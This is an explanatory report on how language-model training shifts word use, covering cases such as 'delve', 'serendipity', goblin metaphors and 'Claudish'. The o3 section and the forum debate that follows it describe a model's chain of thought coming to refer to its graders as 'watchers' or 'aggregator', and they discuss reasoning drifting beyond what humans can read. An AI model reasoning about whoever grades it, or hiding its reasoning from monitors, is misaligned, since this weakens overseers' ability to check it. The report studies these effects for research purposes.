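Outsiders can rarely inspect the activations of a company's chatbot, but they can count the words in its answers. Released models therefore provide much of the evidence about how real training changes word use, but much less about the effect of the KL penalty, because companies seldom disclose β or the reference model. If a released model uses a word oddly, nobody outside the company can tell whether a stronger penalty would have prevented it.

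### Words that became common after preference training

The best-known example is "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts, mostly of biomedical papers, for words whose use rose sharply between 2020 and 2024. They excluded words whose rise had an obvious cause, such as "omicron", and kept those that ChatGPT-3.5 used significantly more than people did when writing abstracts. This left 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore".

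The 21 words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news text and older abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so pretraining on such text probably doesn't explain why ChatGPT uses them so often. They also weren't especially common in any regional variety of English, which is evidence against a popular theory that ChatGPT learned "delve" from raters in countries such as Nigeria. Juzek and Ward suspected that raters everywhere slightly preferred texts containing these words. Their first experiment was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed wary of abstracts that opened with "delve".

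Juzek and Ward (2025) tried again a year later in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 to the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and to the Instruct version, which had also gone through SFT and DPO, and asked each to continue the text. Each version wrote more than two million words.

| Word | Uses per million words, pretrained | Uses per million words, Instruct |
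|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The increase for "nuanced" is more than 8,000%, but the pretrained model's rate probably comes from a single use, so the exact percentage means little. The result for "radar" is an accident of the sample, which included a few abstracts about radar. The overall pattern is more reliable. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the pretrained model did, and it used 813 of them significantly more often than the human authors did in the real second halves.

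For the experiment with raters, Juzek and Ward had the Instruct model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts. They removed versions with notorious words such as "delve", then selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many of the favoured words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. In the 4,039 choices left after excluding inattentive participants, people chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

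This difference from 50% is significant in a chi-square test, but the test treats all choices as independent, and each person made about 19 of them. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that accounts for differences between people and between abstracts. It again estimates the preference at 52.4%, with a z-score of 33.2, but that score tests the preference against zero rather than 50%. The z-score implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the estimate about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, so the experiment is suggestive at best.

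If the preference is real, training could produce a much larger change in word frequency. Reward models and DPO both normally treat the log-odds of a preference as a difference in reward, so a 52.4% preference is a difference of ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.096. At the exact optimum with β at 0.1, abstracts with many of these words would be 2.6 times as likely, relative to plainer ones, as they were under the reference model. With β at 0.05, the factor would be 6.8. "Underscore" became 29 times as common, which would take a preference of about 58% at a β of 0.1, without any rater needing to feel strongly about the word.

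"Nuanced" does not fit this explanation well. It had the largest increase, but people chose the version with more favoured words only 46.6% of the time when that version contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out. By 2025 many people had learned to associate such words with chatbots, but the raters whose choices shaped Llama may not have.

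The overuse seems to extend beyond particular English words to the ideas they express. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes a later comparison by Juzek of GPT-4.1's writing with human news text in 34 languages. In 24 of them, the model overused a verb meaning something like "emphasize". If the model picks the equivalent verb in Polish or Hindi, it is presumably using the verb in its usual sense, but too often.

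### The stage at which a habit appears

Juzek and Ward assumed that SFT contributes little to such habits. If the SFT model is the reference, a habit adds to the KL penalty only if it appears after SFT, during preference training.

Some open developers publish a checkpoint after every stage of training, so researchers can see when a habit appears. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 simple requests, such as "Name a tree". Their answers were very similar. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named, whereas in an older survey only 31% of people named an oak first. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh then gave the same requests to successive checkpoints, including those of the open model OLMo 3.1 32B.

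| OLMo checkpoint | Answers matching the most common answer among the 105 models | "Serendipity" when asked to pick a word |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 23% | 0% |
| After SFT | 54% | 14% |
| After DPO | 58% | 7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57% | 2% |

SFT made by far the largest difference. Part of that step is learning to answer questions, since a pretrained model often continues the text in some other way. Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities that the pretrained models gave to the six or so most popular answers in each category. The most popular answer already had the highest probability in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. SFT seems to have made existing preferences dominant more than it created new ones.

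The frequency of "serendipity" in OLMo's answers rose and then fell during training. Only 395 of OLMo's 2.15 million SFT examples contain the word, but the SFT model picked it in one answer out of seven. A penalty toward that model would have helped keep the word frequent, but later training made it less common. Reverse KL allows this because the penalty grows very little when a policy stops using a word.

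Another habit is less common in the open models tested than in commercial ones, whatever the open models' training stage. *Not X, but When* (2026) counts a "not X, but Y" construction in Mandarin answers to 1,061 prompts. Human writers used it 0.94 times per 10,000 characters, and commercial models used it between 2.38 and 8.68 times. Among 12 open checkpoints of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, some pretrained only and others after SFT or DPO, the highest rate was 1.41 and ten were below 0.5. Ordinary SFT and DPO therefore don't always produce this habit. The commercial models differ from the open ones in size, data and methods, so the comparison doesn't show which part of their training produced it.

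### Which next-token choices change

Counting words misses changes in where a model uses them. A finer method runs the original and tuned models on the same text and compares their probabilities at each token. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) summarises an early comparison of this kind, which found that chat training mostly affected discourse markers, polite phrases and safety disclaimers, and hardly changed the words that carried the content of an answer.

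*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, applies the method to RLVR. It compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on mathematics, one with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and one with a more tightly constrained recipe called SimpleRL. On the tuned models' own solutions, their token probabilities were nearly identical to the original model's at more than 83% of tokens for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. SFT changed the probabilities at many more tokens. Most word choices therefore stayed the same even without a KL penalty, which fits the argument of *RL's Razor*.

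The difference between 83% and 98% may have causes other than the KL penalty. DAPO also sets a looser limit on how fast rare tokens can gain probability, and when the Qwen team varied only that limit on a smaller model, the stricter setting left more tokens unchanged. The two 32-billion-parameter models also reached very different levels of skill.

Numerals and mathematical operators changed least. Common function words, words that direct the reasoning and some fragments of equations changed most, though the amount of change depended more on the position than on the word. For example, "the" was among the most frequent words at heavily changed positions, but its probability barely moved at most of its occurrences. Where RLVR caused a large change, the tuned model's most probable word was usually one that the original model had already ranked in its top three (over 80% of the time for DAPO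 and over 90% for SimpleRL).

These few changes had a large effect on accuracy. The Qwen team let the original model write solutions but replaced its token with that of SimpleRL, the tuned model, at some of the positions where the two differed. Replacing about 38 tokens per solution, or 4%, raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 8% to over 25%, which matched SimpleRL. Putting about 29 of the original model's tokens into SimpleRL's solutions removed the whole gain.

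Many of the replaced words looked interchangeable to a human reader. They could affect the model's reasoning in ways a reader cannot see, as when "check" is used to mean "guess". It could also be only that small changes in phrasing can change the next step in a long solution. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to find a word that shifts the reasoning in the same unexpected direction across many problems.

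### How "goblin" spread through OpenAI's models

In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced the source of its models' growing use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. The company was not alarmed until use of the words rose again with GPT-5.4.

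Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses were concentrated in one of its optional personalities, "Nerdy", which had instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. The instructions could explain some of this difference, but not why the mentions became more frequent from one model to the next.

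OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the outputs with those words. This was unintended, and occurred because the words happened to appear in playful writing, which the reward scored higher.

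The training applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions also increased without them, by nearly the same proportion. This would not happen at the exact optimum of a penalised objective, where the best response to each prompt depends only on the rewards for that prompt. But a real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so a habit learned under one set of instructions can appear under others. A KL penalty on ordinary prompts would only weakly discourage this, because making a rare word almost three times as common adds about a hundredth of a nat of KL divergence per thousand tokens.

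The habit then spread through the SFT data, because developers often reuse a model's outputs as training examples for the next model. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared too often, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The company withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even without the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to suppress them.

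The word "goblin" became more frequent and appeared in new contexts, such as software advice, but it kept a familiar meaning. Readers can easily understand a bug described as a "little goblin".

### When the reference model already has the habit

OpenAI has not published which reference model it used for these models. If it was an SFT model trained on text that often mentioned goblins, mentioning them would no longer count as a departure from it under the KL penalty.

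Suppose people mention goblins in one answer out of 10,000, and reward training triples the odds. The developer trains the next SFT model on the resulting model's answers, makes that SFT model the new reference, and repeats the whole process, including reward training, twice more. Goblins now appear in about 27 answers out of 10,000. As with resets of the reference model, each training log records only one step of the drift, but reusing data is harder to notice because the habit passes from one product to the next.

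Removing the reward doesn't undo the habit. Among equally rewarded answers, the optimum keeps the reference model's odds, so the penalty meant to protect ordinary usage preserves the goblins. Breaking the habit requires only a small KL divergence, less than 0.003 nats per answer in this example, but something has to favour the answers without goblins, so a person must first notice the problem. OpenAI's data filtering avoids this difficulty because it works on the reference model itself.

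Keeping the original reference model throughout would not have helped much either, because the full rise from 1 to 27 answers in 10,000 adds only about 0.006 nats per answer to the KL divergence.

### Words that changed their reference in o3

To get evidence about meaning, researchers have to establish what a model's words stand for. OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) did this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* for a few terms in the chain of thought of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. They looked at checkpoints from a period of reinforcement learning that was aimed at capabilities and came before any safety training.

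At each checkpoint, the model worked through five test scenarios. The researchers recorded how often it used "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", and whether each use referred to something in the scenario's story or something outside it, such as whoever might be grading the model. In a scenario about a factory's records, for example, "watchers" could mean the factory's inspectors or the people running the test. The model rarely used these words early in training but used them more often later, when a larger share of the uses referred to things outside the story.

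This is the most direct evidence from a released product line that a model's words can change meaning during training. Word counts would have shown only the rise in frequency. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the terms were hard to identify and required extensive manual review because they are ordinary words used in plausible places. Strange words such as "disclaim" and "overshadows", which also occur in o3's reasoning, are much easier to spot.

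It is less certain how far the meanings changed. "Watchers" may have meant "those who watch" throughout, while the model came to use it more often for people watching from outside, just as "the president" refers to a different person after an election without changing its meaning. Using "aggregator" for a grading system is further from normal usage. The early measurements also rest on few uses, so the starting share is imprecise. But whether or not the meaning of "watchers" changed, a reader who takes the word to refer to characters in the story misunderstands the text, so this is at least pragmatic drift.

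A KL penalty might do little to prevent this unusual word use. As with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's switches into Chinese, the first unusual use adds the most to the penalty. Once "aggregator" has meant a grader earlier in the text, the reference model assigns a higher probability to that use, so repeating it adds much less. OpenAI has not disclosed whether o3's training included a KL penalty.

### Is drift in meaning the default?

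In 2026, researchers debated in online forums whether other models would change in the same way. Some argued that drift happens by default when a reward depends only on the outcome, while others thought o3 and related models were unusual.

Those who expect drift pointed out that the new uses of "watchers" and similar terms appeared before safety training. They added that o3's loops of repeated words seem to have come mostly from later safety training, which applied SFT directly to the chain of thought. They thought the loops might be an accident of that procedure, but that the changes of meaning were not, since they came earlier. They also cited DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers had to add readable examples and a language reward to make its successor more readable. One of them compared o3's reasoning before safety training to personal notes on a phone, written in a shorthand that has evolved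 until nobody else can read it.

The sceptics replied that they had read many chains of thought from DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemini, Grok, GLM and Kimi models and found nothing nearly as strange. Some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. Similar oddities in GPT-5 add only weak evidence, because OpenAI may have trained it partly on o3's reasoning. People often invent jargon like "watchers" for graders.

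One sceptic examined DeepSeek V3.2, whose developers penalise long reasoning. On puzzles about animals, the model began to abbreviate names, but the abbreviations sometimes took more tokens than the full words. "Dg" takes two tokens and "Dog" takes one, and spelling out the words in one abbreviated passage reduced it from 92 tokens to 89. The model also occasionally put a Chinese phrase into its English, once with a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a mistake people make when they type Chinese phonetically. Both details suggest that the model was imitating people's hasty notes rather than developing a compressed private language, so its shorthand came from its default semantics.

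Those who expect drift had also relied on Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, which reported frequent nonsense from R1 as well as R1-Zero. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran the R1 experiment with Jose's code but a different hosting company. The model answered 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored how illegible the reasoning was.

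| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 5 or more | 35% | 0.5% |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 37% | 41% |
| Incorrect answers | 40% | 29% |

R1 wrote more clearly and answered more accurately on the new host, so the original host had probably set the model up badly. Of the 60 most illegible responses in the original run, 42 led to wrong answers. Jose found the re-run convincing and agreed that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. He still thinks that models get some use out of their illegible text, and that newer evidence supports the wider case for drift. When studying released models, researchers can mistake gibberish caused by a faulty server for a product of training.

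Much of the remaining disagreement concerns models whose reasoning is easy to read, such as Anthropic's Claude. Those who expect drift say that Claude's chains of thought have been under pressure to look presentable, because Anthropic trained directly on the reasoning of earlier models and later models learned from their text. On this view, Claude's legible reasoning is little evidence of what reinforcement learning does on its own. The sceptics objected that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because its supporters count illegible reasoning as evidence for it and attribute legible reasoning to intervention by the developers. They also noted that the one intervention with a known result, OpenAI's safety training of o3, made the reasoning harder to read.

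The sceptics have the stronger case on gibberish, which outside OpenAI's models is rare or has other explanations. There is much less evidence on changes of meaning. Readers are unlikely to notice when a word such as "scoreboard" takes on a new sense, and nobody in the forum arguments cites a checkpoint-by-checkpoint measurement like OpenAI's for another model family. Researchers could settle more of this by training an open model for correct answers alone, leaving its chain of thought untouched, and tracking what its terms refer to at several values of β.

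### Claudish

Some users find Claude hard to read. "Claudish" is a nickname for the prose of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and sometimes of similar agents. *Compile by Training* (2026) lists its features as explicit contrasts, metaphors of gates, boundaries and "load-bearing" structure, and compounds such as "X-shaped" and "X-gated". The evidence is mainly users' descriptions. These descriptions don't compare Claude with its pretrained version or count the words, so they can show what bothers readers but not how training produced it.

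In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng explains that most of the vocabulary already exists in software engineering and other technical fields. Claude is unusual in how often it uses these terms, how it combines them, and how much it packs into a sentence. By this account, the words keep their specialist meanings, and readers have difficulty because few of them know all the fields involved. A reference model trained on human text would also have learned those meanings, so each term might add little to a KL penalty when the subject is technical.

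A software developer's post on slhck.info (2026) gives an example that seems hard to understand even with a dictionary: "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link". The developer has the impression that Claude writes such sentences more often after working by itself for a while, through long reasoning or many tool calls. That would fit with the model writing as if its reader had followed all of the work.

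The same post describes how Claude, when asked to correct a report, may label a finding "Retracted" or write that a cause was "misstated", although readers of the new version never saw the old one. Both words have their dictionary meanings and the sentence may be true, but readers can't tell what it refers to because the information they need is in the conversation that produced the document. A KL penalty toward a reference model that receives the same conversation would do little to discourage this, since the words are fairly likely in that context.

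Deng's group built a translator between Claudish and plain English, with instructions to preserve meaning in both directions. This suggests that much of Claudish has plain equivalents, though *Compile by Training* presents the translator as a demonstration and doesn't measure how much meaning survives. Deng also says that regular users learn to read the style directly, and he has caught himself calling things "byte-identical" or "gated". A colleague who receives the agent's report without having worked with the agent hasn't had that practice.
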